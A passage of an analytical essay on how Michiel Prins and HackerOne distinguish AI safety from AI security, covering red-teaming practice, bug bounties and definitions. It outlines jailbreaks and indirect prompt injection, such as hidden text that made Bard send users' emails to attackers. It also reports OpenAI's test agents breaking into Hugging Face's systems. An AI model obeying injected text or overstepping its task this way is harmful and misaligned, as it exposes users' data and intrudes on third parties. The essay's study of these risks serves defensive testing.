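# Michiel Prins on the difference between AI safety and AI security

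## Who Michiel Prins is and what he has said about AI

Michiel Prins is a computer security researcher and a co-founder of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay independent hackers for finding flaws in its customers' software. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about the risks of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. In a 2025 webinar, he and Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI-testing company Haize Labs, said that AI security protects an AI system from the outside world, while AI safety protects the outside world from the AI system.

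Prins came to the subject from conventional hacking. He has a degree in computer science from Hanze University Groningen, in the Netherlands. The Org's *Michiel Prins*, a career profile, lists early research on vulnerability scanners at the security firm Fox-IT and a job as a security engineer at Factlink. He also co-founded Online 24, a penetration-testing firm, which clients hire to break into their systems and report how it got in. According to his official biography, HackerOne's *Michiel Prins*, Online 24's clients included Twitter, Facebook, Evernote and Airbnb. He has worked at HackerOne since August 2012 and is its senior director of product management. Neither account describes any work on machine learning.

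SecurityBrief's *Michiel Prins stories* reports that hackers had earned $100 million through HackerOne by May 2020. SecurityBrief later put a single year's payouts at $81 million, up 13% on the year before. HackerOne now also sells tests of AI products for both safety and security, which it advertises on a sales page titled *AI Security & Safety*. The distinction Prins draws between the two is therefore also a distinction between two of his employer's services, and most of the record of what he has said comes from its website.

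### The terms of the trade

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. For example, Google paid three hackers $20,000 for reporting a way to steal a user's emails through its assistant Bard, according to HackerOne's *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

Red teaming means having people try to make a system fail, as an attacker or a determined user would. For example, contestants at the hacking convention DEF CON tried to break chatbots, according to one contestant's account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much red teaming tests guardrails, which are the filters, instructions and training measures meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output, such as the steps for making an illegal drug.

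A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its guardrails. In *Recap*, his write-up of a HackerOne question session, Dane Sherrets quotes the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear on a well-known case in which someone got a sales chatbot to agree to sell a car by telling it to say yes to any offer. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads, as when an attacker emails hidden instructions to an assistant that answers its owner's mail.

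The hacker Joseph Thacker, speaking in the same session, said that jailbreaking targets the model's developers, while prompt injection targets whoever built a product on top of the model. His own findings showed that attackers could use prompt injection to steal a victim's entire chat history and files, so he objected to the idea that it only makes a model say embarrassing things.

Computer security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An AI assistant that leaks private emails breaks confidentiality. Slipping false records into a model's training data damages its integrity, and flooding the model with heavy requests until it stops answering takes away its availability.

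### 2023: two predictions, both about security

The earliest record of Prins's views on AI is *Generative AI and Security*, a HackerOne post he signed alone and published ahead of Black Hat, a security conference where he was due to speak on 10 August 2023. In it, he made two predictions. The sentence announcing them uses "we", but he changed this to "I" in *What Generative AI Means for Security*, a shorter version published at the news site DataBreachToday, so it is fair to take them as his own.

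He predicted that malicious uses of AI would outpace defensive ones "in the short term, and possibly indefinitely", because criminals would adopt the new tools as eagerly as defenders and might gain more from them. He expected deception to improve most. Few people fall for a text message in which their chief executive asks for 500 gift cards, but a phone call from the chief executive's own number, in the right voice, with answers to questions in real time, would be more convincing. He also expected AI to end "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works, because a model can search enormous datasets for useful details. HackerOne's research had found that 64% of security professionals said their organisation had a culture of security through obscurity.

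Prins's argument shows that attackers will gain, which few would dispute, but it offers little beyond the word "potentially" to support the claim that they will gain *more* than defenders. One of his own examples suggests the opposite. He thought cheap generative AI might end cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other people's browsers, along with other old and stubborn flaws. That would be a large win for defenders.

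Reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that both attackers and defenders have gained. On 31 July, IST, a security policy institute, held a panel that discussed a breakout involving OpenAI and a record surge of Microsoft patches. Constantin (2026), in *In one week, AI proved it can break in and lock down*, described the same kind of tool finding vulnerabilities for defenders to fix and exploiting vulnerabilities to break in, days apart. Neither source measures who is ahead, and the short-term half of the prediction could still be right.

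Prins also predicted that attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can try to get in, would grow exponentially for three reasons. People who do not fully understand code would ship more of it, because a model could write it for them. Companies would hoard more data to feed their models, making breaches larger and targets more tempting. And developers were rushing AI features into products without knowing how others might abuse them, which would lead to new kinds of attack. For this last problem, he pointed readers to a list of the ten main vulnerabilities of language-model applications from OWASP, a project that publishes software security guides.

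HackerOne (2026) gives this prediction some support, reporting that validated prompt injection vulnerabilities rose 540% in a year. But the figure comes from a press release for a prompt injection testing product, and the number of reports can rise because more companies invite them, even if there are no more flaws to find.

Neither prediction involves harmful output, the core of what Prins would later call safety. The faked phone call comes closest, since its victims are people outside the AI system, but Prins treats it as an attacker's tool and groups it with other cybercrime.

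Prins's next post on the subject, *The Hacker Perspective on Generative AI and Cybersecurity*, has the same focus and mostly quotes other hackers. The post is undated but cites a survey that HackerOne released in late 2023. It also lists the risks that he and Thacker had presented at Black Hat: preventable breaches, lost revenue and reputation, higher compliance costs, weaker competitiveness and a poorer return on development spending. These are all losses to the company that deploys the AI. The list covers harm to users or the public only insofar as it might lead to a breach or scandal for the company.

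Most of the technical material in the post comes from Thacker. He explains how attackers can use prompt injection to steal data. The attacker takes control of the text the model uses to decide which functions to call, then has the model send the attacker data through its web browser. Thacker thought the problem was probably solvable but acknowledged that this was not yet settled.

He was also worried about agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. The most useful data for an agent is often private, and agents tend to combine access to such data with the ability to act, which leaves the most sensitive information within an attacker's reach. Another hacker, Roni Carta, pointed out that ChatGPT invents names of software libraries and that attackers can exploit these names. The model makes this mistake without being attacked, but the post presents it as a security problem, like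 everything else it covers.

### Safety enters, under three signatures

A US executive order of 30 October 2023 told federal agencies to develop guidelines for AI "safety and security", including procedures for red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) supports the order's general aim but calls red teaming, described at that level of detail, "strikingly vague". This vague official demand was a business opportunity for a company that already organised hackers to attack software.

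HackerOne responded by describing its own method in *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Sherrets and Prins. Alex Rice is a co-founder of the company and its chief technology officer, and Sherrets advises its customers on AI testing. The playbook is undated, but they call the executive order recent and cite the late-2023 survey, which places it at the end of 2023 or soon after. They write that bug bounties work for security vulnerabilities but that "AI safety requires a new approach", and they set out how safety tests should run. They define neither safety nor security. The fullest remarks on what safety involves are quotations from Sherrets, so the playbook is good evidence that Prins accepted by then that the two need different methods, but poor evidence that he had worked out how the terms differ in meaning.

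When Prins spoke for himself in those months, he again talked about security. In Enterprise Security Tech's *HackerOne* (2023), a set of forecasts published on 15 December, he predicted that red teaming would play "an increasingly central role in ensuring the security of this new technology". He cited the executive order in support but left out its reference to safety.

In an announcement reported by Security Informed at the end of February 2024, HackerOne said it offered "both AI safety and AI security red teaming exercises" and that more than 200 hackers had submitted over 1,200 safety and security vulnerabilities in AI products since January 2023. In his quotation in the announcement, Prins discusses human creativity and the company's new AI assistant but does not distinguish safety from security.

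HackerOne published definitions of AI safety and AI security without Prins's name on them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* has no byline. The article on a safety test for Snap, the company behind Snapchat, is signed "HackerOne Team". HackerOne's *The Ultimate Guide to Managing Ethical and Security Risks in AI* also names no author. It dates from March 2024 or later, because it cites a hackers' write-up from that month.

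The guide repeats long stretches of Prins's 2023 posts almost word for word, including a joke about the dark-web price of data "per kilogram", and prints the company's definitions of safety and security a few pages later. The repetition isn't evidence that he wrote the definitions too, because the borrowed passages are about attackers and attack surfaces, and the guide also incorporates the playbook and a good deal of other company material.

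The podcast Enterprise Security Weekly (2025) released an interview with Prins on 26 January 2025. The summary in SC Media's *AI Red Teaming Comes to Bug Bounties* presents AI red teaming as a new service, "unlike anything bug hunters have ever tackled before", and Security Weekly listed the playbook and the Snap article as background reading. The summary is too brief to show whether he explained the difference between AI safety and AI security on air. The evidence that Prins himself had a worked-out distinction in 2023 and 2024 is slight, because it consists only of the playbook, which he wrote with two other people.

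### The 2025 webinar and after

Prins still gave much of his attention to security around the time of the interview. His post from that period, *Welcome, Hackbots*, set rules for AI tools that hunt for vulnerabilities on HackerOne's platform. A human expert had to confirm each finding before submitting it, and the operator was responsible for whatever the tool did. Prins asked whether such tools were replacing human researchers and answered "Absolutely not", because they lacked the creativity and judgement to exploit a flaw from start to finish. His answer applied to the tools of early 2025. In November 2026, Zorz (2026) put the same question to Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*.

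The webinar with Tang took place on 25 June 2025, according to SecurityBuzz's *Is Your AI Deployment Risky?* (2025). Its advance publicity used "safety" loosely, as if it were interchangeable with "risk". SecurityBuzz's announcement refers to leaders responsible for "AI safety", while HackerOne's refers to leaders responsible for "AI risk".

The careful wording comes from HackerOne's summary of the event, *Is Your AI Deployment a Risk Waiting to Happen?*, which adds reliability as a third category. This is the clearest statement of the distinction with Prins's name attached, but "HackerOne Team" signed the summary, and it credits the framework to Prins and Tang together. It quotes Prins directly twice, once on the need to keep testing as systems change and once on preparation: "You really don't want to be caught not doing your homework." Neither quotation contains the distinction.

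Sprague gave Prins firmer credit some months later. In *AI Security vs. AI Safety*, which draws on surveys from the summer of 2025, she wrote that he had "described this critical distinction well in a recent webinar", and she did not mention Tang. The word "described" leaves open where the idea came from.

The latest text Prins has signed, *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026), is about the company's own AI. Prins and Singh, who leads product strategy at HackerOne, explain that by default the company's agents cannot pay out a bounty until a human approves it, which protects people from an agent's mistakes. Outside hackers may also attack the agents through HackerOne's own bug bounty, a measure that protects the agents from intruders. Singh and Prins present both measures as parts of responsible AI, without sorting them into safety and security.

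## Where Prins draws the line, and the cases that test it

In the 2025 account, HackerOne's webinar summary defines AI security as protecting an AI system "from threats from the outside world" and AI safety as protecting the outside world from the system, for example from toxic outputs. AI reliability means making sure the system behaves as expected. HackerOne calls the three "distinct but interconnected".

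Prins's definitions of security and safety differ only in whether the harm is done to the AI system (security) or by it (safety). Applying them requires knowing what was harmed, but not whether anyone intended the harm. The word "threats" suggests an attacker, but a flood at a data centre also threatens an AI system from outside.

Reliability overlaps with both safety and security, because an AI system that behaves unexpectedly may hurt its users, its owner or nobody. Tang traced problems with all three to one cause: AI is "extremely sensitive", so slightly different inputs can produce wildly different outputs. A customer who rephrases a question may get a wrong answer, and an attacker who tries enough phrasings may find one that gets past the guardrails. The security engineer Eric Rescorla similarly writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that AI systems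 can misbehave badly with no adversary present, and that attackers can construct inputs to get the results they choose.

Sensitivity doesn't explain every failure, though. A thief can copy a model's files without any unusual input, and a hiring model that marks down every applicant from one group is consistently wrong. HackerOne's paraphrase of Tang is more careful than the quotation, since it attributes only "many failures" to unexpected outputs.

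### Two other versions from HackerOne

HackerOne distinguishes the two terms differently on an unsigned page. It describes safety testing as preventing AI systems from generating harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions or offensive language. It says security testing aims to stop "bad actors" from abusing the AI, for example to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems around it.

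Both halves of the definition are narrower than what Prins and Tang said. The safety half leaves out harm to people outside the system that involves no offensive text, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The security half requires a bad actor, which makes intent part of the definition. It also mainly protects the systems that contain the AI, treating the AI as the attacker's way in, so it covers the theft of a model poorly.

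Sprague's version is closer to the webinar's. She writes that security chiefs must protect against "what AI systems might do" and defend against "what others might do to them", which restates the direction criterion. She calls security and safety "inseparable pillars" but defines them separately, so she seems to mean that a company needs both. Her warning about security failures involves both, because attackers who get in can turn a company's AI against its customers, who are outside the system.

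### Sorting by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three computer scientists at Ohio State University, proposed a different line in the month of the webinar. Their own *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing "unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". The distinction therefore rests on intent, with accidental failures classed as safety problems and deliberate exploitation as a security problem.

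Lin, Sun and Shroff use the example of Alice sending Bob a message to explain why intent should matter. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number she computes from the text. Bob recomputes it and notices if the two numbers differ. But Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can compute a new checksum for her version, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key for Bob to detect the change. Bob receives a corrupted message in both cases, but the remedies differ. Lin, Sun and Shroff want the words "safety" and "security" to reflect that difference.

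In an October 2025 talk, Lin applied this reasoning to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. If the advice comes from biased training data, it is a safety problem and the fix is better training. If it comes from a jailbreak or a prompt injection, it is a security problem and the fix is to check and filter the chatbot's input.

Safety and security remedies are harder to separate for language models than for Alice's message. Lin, Sun and Shroff list content filters as a safety tool, while Lin's talk recommends filtering against attacks. Training is also a remedy for both, since the three list adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, as a security tool.

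*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, nevertheless adopts the definition. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives a useful example of sorting by intent. A company tells its AI agent that refunds above $50 require approval. An attacker may trick the agent into breaking that rule, or the agent may break it by mistake. Whether the rule is a security requirement or a safety requirement depends on which of these the company has in mind, and that can't be determined from the rule itself. The researchers chose not to use the two definitions to decide what to study, which seems sensible because the company needs the agent to follow the rule either way.

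### Direction and intent together

The direction criterion predates Prins and Tang. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for separating the two meanings of a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, credits a short version of it to Bloomfield and Rushby but calls it "not a complete definition". The confusion between safety and security is also older than modern AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared how people used the two words in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

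A year before the webinar, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the two goals by the direction of harm, though its wording for security also mentions malicious actors. The paper treats the presence of an adversary as a separate question. Security work usually assumes an adversary and safety work usually does not, but safety researchers increasingly have to.

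Attackers matter to them because an attacker who knows how to trigger a failure can cause it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million tries. Developers can therefore use past data to estimate the risk of accidents, but they have to plan for the worst case against attackers.

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone managing AI risk should explicitly pursue both safety and security, because people who name only one tend to forget the other. They searched a 2023 report on a Meta language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a discussion of AI security. Malicious use shows why forgetting one goal is a problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which works on people who ask plainly and give up, but determined users look for ways around the refusal, so it needs protection too. The two goals can also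 conflict. For example, adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but can make it less accurate for ordinary users.

Direction and intent are separate questions, so each case has two answers. The table below sorts seven cases by where their most obvious damage falls. Data that a system holds counts as part of that system, as is usual in computer security.

| | Someone causes the failure on purpose | Nobody does |
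|---|---|---|
| **Harm runs inward, to the AI system and what it holds** | Hidden text makes an assistant leak its user's email. A thief steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. | A model reveals private data unprompted. |
| **Harm runs outward, to people and things outside** | A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get dangerous instructions. | Air Canada's chatbot misstates a refund policy. A hiring model is biased. OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's computers. |

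Under Prins and Tang's criterion, the top row is security and the bottom row is safety. Under Lin, Sun and Shroff's, the left column is security and the right column is safety. Under both criteria, the stolen weights are a security problem and the biased hiring model is a safety problem.

They also agree about Air Canada, the example HackerOne cites in its summary of the webinar. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this argument "a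 remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages.

HackerOne describes the case as a "chatbot hallucination" that led to a court ruling, but a small-claims tribunal decided it. The tribunal noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the wrong answer may have come from an old script rather than generative AI. Still, the case shows what reliability adds to the 2025 account. A polite, false statement about refunds is hardly toxic, so someone who took HackerOne's definition of safety literally, as preventing harmful content, could miss it.

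### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are the clearest case in which the two criteria lead to different classifications. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The danger is to people outside the system, so by direction this is a safety problem. But the user defeated the guardrails on purpose, so by intent it is a security problem, and Lin, Sun and Shroff list jailbreaking under security. HackerOne treats it as both in a single post, *Rethinking Risk in the Age of AI*, which counts jailbreaking among the "attack vectors targeting these AI systems" and then describes a jailbreak challenge run for the AI company Anthropic as a test of its "AI safety defenses".

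Even the direction criterion doesn't give a single answer for jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues argue that the guardrail is a property of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure whether or not the output is useful to a bomb-maker. They are responding to critics who think jailbreaks matter little because the bomb-making instructions that jailbroken models produced were naive and impractical. On this view, a jailbreak first harms the system by breaking its guardrail, and may then harm the outside world.

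This is a good reason to study attacks on guardrails before models become capable of helping with serious crimes. It is less convincing as a way to sort problems into safety and security, because it would turn every instruction a developer gives a model into a security property. For example, if a shop told its chatbot not to discuss competitors, a customer who got it to compare prices would count as having breached the shop's security.

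The intent criterion is also hard to apply to jailbreaks, because the developer usually can't see the user's intent. A novelist and a poisoner can send the same prompt and receive the same reply. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which casual users feed a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. A developer can judge direction from the output and its likely effects, without guessing what the user wanted.

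### Leaks

The direction criterion is hard to apply to leaks because the data belong, in different senses, to both the system and a person outside it. When hidden text makes an assistant send its user's email to an attacker, the assistant has lost confidential data, which is an inward harm, but the user suffers. HackerOne treats the theft of emails through Google's Bard as a security case. The intent criterion gives the same result more easily, since someone planted the text.

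A leak with no attacker is harder to classify. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and a model might output someone's private details to a user who asked about something else. Judged by intent, this is a safety problem because nobody attacked the model, but the loss of confidentiality suggests security. The webinar's wording fits safety better, because no threat came from outside and the victim is part of the outside world. The table puts the case on the inward side only because it counts data as part of the system.

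Sprague's article has the same problem. She makes confidentiality part of AI security, then lists "revealing sensitive information" as an AI safety problem, next to offensive language and dangerous instructions. This could be consistent if she sorts by what the AI does, treating a leak through the model's own answers as bad behaviour and a stolen database as a break-in. But her safety risks include models that people have manipulated into producing confidential outputs, so the Bard theft would count as safety for her and as security on her company's page. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which otherwise separates the two fields by direction, treats privacy as an area where they overlap.

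### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said the agents were running on its models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. In its technical report, OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended" and wrote that the models had also attacked its own research infrastructure.

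In this case, the direction depends on which company's system you start from. OpenAI's AI harmed an outside company, which makes the break-in a safety failure at OpenAI. For Hugging Face, the intruder came from outside, and its disclosure reads like any other report of a security breach. Yet its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying the incident showed that "AI safety" would not be solved by one company working in secret.

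Intent is no easier to settle. No one at OpenAI wanted the break-in, so by Lin, Sun and Shroff's definition it looks like an accident. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought it had simply cheated. But Hugging Face's staff faced an intruder that worked towards a goal, and needed the same defences as they would against a criminal.

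AI agents weaken the main argument for sorting by intent. In the example of Alice and Bob, accidents behave like noise and only people behave like Eve, the adversary, so each has its own remedy. But an AI agent can cause an accident that behaves like Eve.

### Goals and owners

The best defense of Prins's distinction is that it separates goals, and the people responsible for them, so one incident may involve both safety and security. HackerOne's summary supports this reading. It calls the three categories interconnected, compares an AI system to a modern car with many complex parts, and concludes that no single team can manage the risk. It recommends councils of security, legal, engineering, product and privacy staff.

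This reading makes the awkward cases easier to handle. After a jailbreak, one group has to decide which answers are too dangerous to give, and another has to stop users from getting round that decision. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment, the work of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines safety and security so that they overlap. Safety covers unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security covers protecting the system against attackers. Under these definitions, a prompt injection that leads an agent to do something dangerous is a failure of both.

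If one incident can count as both a safety failure and a security failure, a company can't use Prins's line to count how many of each it had last year unless it adds a rule about double counting. The line also doesn't settle who is to blame. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law a company with no guardrails could be liable for harm its model causes, while a company whose users got round well-made guardrails might not be, because the users' actions may break the causal link. The harm runs outward in both cases, so a court would have to consider what the users did, which the direction criterion leaves out.

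## What the distinction changes in testing

Safety tests and security tests can use the same people and many of the same tricks. They differ mainly in how a company confirms what a tester finds. In a conventional bug bounty, a hacker reports a way into a system, staff repeat the steps, and the report is valid if they get in too. A harmful output is harder to confirm because people disagree about what is harmful, and a model may answer differently when asked again.

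In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University call a risk "dissentive" when people may dispute its definition or seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" when people agree that the output is unacceptable in any context, as with leaked private data. These terms don't exactly match Prins's. A model that writes phishing material for criminals is a consentive risk, even though it harms people outside the system. But much of what HackerOne sells as safety testing concerns dissentive risks, so someone has to decide what counts as harm before the testing starts.

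This is probably the best argument for Rice and colleagues' claim that AI safety "requires a new approach". Their playbook lists seven changes to the bug bounty, with a sentence or two on each, but doesn't spell the argument out.

### The playbook's changes to the bug bounty

Rice, Sherrets and Prins recommend a team of 15 to 25 testers with varied backgrounds, some skilled at prompting and others simply curious. They think collaboration matters more than it usually does in security testing. Most engagements last 15 to 60 days and examine a specific aspect of safety, although a handful of customers have kept one running with no end date.

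AI testers also need more information than traditional security testers. They have to know what the AI is for, where it will run and which safety features it already has, because these determine what counts as a failure. Sherrets points out that an image generator on a social network has a very different threat model from a medical chatbot. A detailed description of a wound could be unacceptable in a children's app and necessary in a hospital.

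Most of the work is private because the findings are sensitive. The exception in the playbook is a 2021 contest in which Twitter invited the public to look for bias in the algorithms that cropped its users' images.

Testers receive a fixed fee for taking part, plus rewards for specific results. An ordinary bounty pays nothing to someone who searches for two weeks without success, but a failed search by a good tester is useful to a company that wants to know whether its guardrails hold. Because the work can expose testers to disturbing material, they must be adults who have explicitly agreed to it. The playbook also calls for mental health support and regular breaks.

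As evidence for the method, Rice and colleagues report in the playbook that a team of 18 made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours of one engagement and more than 100 in two weeks. One tester quickly got an image model to produce a swastika despite significant protections. These results show that such a team can find many failures in a guarded model, but not that the seven changes are the reason. Rice and colleagues report no comparison with a smaller team, a standard bounty or an automated tool. They also don't say how serious the findings were, or how many of them were different ways to exploit the same gap. They write that the model is now "far more resilient" against this kind of abuse, but give no measurement.

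### Forbidden images at Snap

HackerOne's article on its work for Snap shows how a safety test can define a finding. Snap ran the test before launching its first text-to-image product. The underlying models already had guardrails, but Snap was worried about harm to young people and wanted to know what could still get through. Its safety team had identified eight categories of harmful imagery, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders. Snap and HackerOne chose 21 researchers from around the world to try to produce such images.

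A category such as "violence" is too vague to base a reward on, so Snap borrowed from capture the flag, a hacking game in which players compete to find particular items. Each flag was a written description of one image that would break Snap's rules, and each had a reward. One described a sad, overweight girl looking at a thinner reflection of herself. That illustration could be acceptable in a novel, so the definition of harm depended heavily on who uses Snapchat.

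Sherrets explained that staff can't rely on recreating a result to check a report, as they usually would, because a generative model gives a different answer each time. Snap instead judged the images themselves. When several researchers submitted images for the same flag, it paid the bounty for the most realistic one. It also paid bonuses for any data it fed back into the model, which gave researchers who missed the bounty a reason to keep going.

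Snap removed each flag once someone had captured it, so that the researchers would move on to what was left. The first round had over 100 flags. The second had ten, which Snap expected to be much harder and offered more money for, and only four of the 21 researchers captured any. Because Snap had chosen harder targets, this result isn't evidence that the model had become safer between rounds.

Paying for one successful image also reveals little about how often a guardrail fails. Someone can capture the flag whether the guardrail fails once in ten thousand tries or every other time. Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, said in HackerOne's *Celebrating 10 Years of Partnership* that red teaming shows what is possible, which may not be what is likely. But the exercise did supply prompts for Snap's safety benchmark, and running those repeatedly could give some idea of how often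 the failures occur.

To protect the researchers' welfare, HackerOne also vetted them, asked how much offensive material they could tolerate, and blurred harmful images on its platform until someone chose to see them.

### Stolen emails at Google

HackerOne's example of a security test is the theft of emails through Bard. In September 2023, Google gave Bard access to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Within a day, hackers showed that Bard was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

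Either the private data reached the attacker or it didn't, and everyone agrees that it shouldn't, so nobody had to describe the harm in advance or pick the best of five attempts. Google could also fix the vulnerability. Singh's *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration* describes a version of the attack that Joseph Thacker, Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake reported on 19 September, and a month later Google confirmed that a fix was in place. Snap had no single vulnerability to fix, because there are countless ways to describe a forbidden picture.

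HackerOne credits the $20,000 finding to Thacker, Justin Gardner and Roni Carta. Carta (2024) writes in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* that he and Gardner reported the email theft, while Thacker's team independently found a similar flaw. Google also paid a $1,337 bonus. Google ran the event itself, so the case isn't evidence about HackerOne's own security testing.

Carta's account also weakens the playbook's contrast between safety and security testing. The hackers at Google's event collaborated closely. At a session in Las Vegas, Google's engineers answered their questions, checked source code and told them whether an idea was worth pursuing, so these security testers also had inside help. Bard refused some of Carta and Gardner's requests, and they had to get round a filter, much as Snap's researchers did.

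A question from Thacker led the engineers to discover that Google had chosen a secret key badly. They debated in front of the hackers whether to pay for a weakness that outsiders probably couldn't exploit, and settled on $1,000. Collaboration and advance information therefore seem to suit AI testing in general. The need to define harm beforehand and look after the people who will see it is more specific to safety.

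### Prins's later advice

In the 2025 webinar that distinguished between security, safety and reliability, Prins and Tang recommended two documents, according to HackerOne's summary. One is a code of conduct for the AI system, which sets out acceptable behaviour and red lines for its particular use. The other is a threat model, which maps possible entry points and attack scenarios, from prompt injection to data leaks.

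The code of conduct is mostly for safety in Prins's sense, and the threat model is mostly for security. Snap's flags were in effect a very detailed code of conduct. A company that hires safety testers without such a code can expect to argue over each submission.

Prins added that a system takes on new risk with every change, such as a new model, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or a new connection to a tool. This fits Tang's point about sensitivity, because an instruction meant to make a chatbot friendlier could also make it easier to manipulate. Retesting everything by hand would be slow, so Prins and Tang recommended that human testers look for new kinds of failure and that automated tools then check for them repeatedly. The advice is sensible, but it also describes what their companies sell, since HackerOne supplies human testers and Haize Labs supplies automated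 tools.

Prins also favours mixing novices with specialists, which he called "fresh eyes and expert eyes" in a webinar with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. HackerOne's *8 AI Cybersecurity Concepts Every CISO Must Know* quotes him saying he has seen people with no AI education, probably on their first attempt, defeat protections built by "very smart people".

Snap's experience supports him. Arbisser was surprised that many of the researchers who got past the filters knew little about AI. Most of their workarounds described a scene creatively, in words the model didn't recognise as harmful. But the Bard attack also relied on detailed knowledge of web security, so expertise probably matters more for stealing data than for eliciting a forbidden picture.

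### What HackerOne counts

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024) classed 55% of all AI vulnerability reports as safety issues, although only a limited number of programmes accepted them. Crouse (2024), in *HackerOne: 48% of Security Professionals Believe AI Is Risky*, lists the other common types: business logic errors at 30%, prompt injection at 11%, and data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information at 3% each.

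HackerOne attributes the high share for safety to a "lower barrier to entry", meaning that it is easier to submit a valid safety report. The share doesn't mean that safety problems were more dangerous. HackerOne accordingly paid less for them, with an average of $401 for a safety report and $689 for a security report. It calls safety bounties "slightly lower", but they were about 42% lower.

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) recorded a 210% rise in valid AI reports and attributed 65% of the rise to security and 35% to safety. If the 55% figure for safety also held for valid reports in 2024, safety would have made up about 41% of all valid AI reports in 2025, and safety reports would still have more than doubled in number. Part of the shift may also come from relabelling, because in 2025 HackerOne described safety as including "ethical misuse or output integrity", whereas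 it had previously stressed harmful content.

The number of programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report grew by 270% in the same year, faster than the number of reports, so the average programme received fewer. In its tenth annual report, HackerOne (2026) said that valid AI reports had grown by 222% over two years. It had already reported 210% growth for the first of those years, so the second would have added almost nothing, unless HackerOne changed how it counted. None of these figures measures how much harm the reports prevented.

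HackerOne has a commercial interest in making the need for testing look large. Its press release *Nearly Half of Security Professionals Agree GenAI Is One of Their Biggest* (2024) reported that 68% of surveyed security professionals called external review the most effective way to find AI safety and security issues, and that the company's AI red teaming business had grown 200% in a quarter. In the release, Prins conceded that the industry was "still reaching" a consensus on best practice, but said that some tactics had clearly worked. He supported this with a list of customers who trusted outside researchers, including Anthropic, Adobe and Snap, rather than a measured result.

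### A loosely defined practice

Feffer and his colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They called the practice "ill-structured" and found no agreement on what AI red teaming covers, how to organise it or how to judge its success. Some testers with little time kept probing wherever harmful outputs came easily, which left harder areas untested. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model, and none of the published accounts gave the full cost.

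Feffer and colleagues see value in red teaming, which in every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object to treating it as a cure for every risk, which they say verges on "security theater". They propose a list of questions that organisers should answer before, during and after a test.

The playbook addresses many of the planning questions by requiring organisers to agree on a threat model with the customer, choose a varied team and set a duration. HackerOne's testers get weeks, while crowdworkers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Because the fee is fixed, testers risk less by attempting something difficult. Snap also retires captured flags, which counters the habit of returning to easy targets.

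The playbook has much less on what happens afterwards. It sets no threshold for acceptable risk and doesn't explain who should see the findings, how the customer should check that a fix works, or who is accountable if it doesn't. The preference for private engagements makes these omissions more serious, because outsiders can't look for the answers themselves. In *DEF CON 33*, a HackerOne report from the 2025 hacking convention, Bozdemir wrote that discussion had moved beyond defining AI red teaming to making it repeatable. Repeatable tests would help, but they still need an agreed measure of success.

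### Legal protection for safety testers

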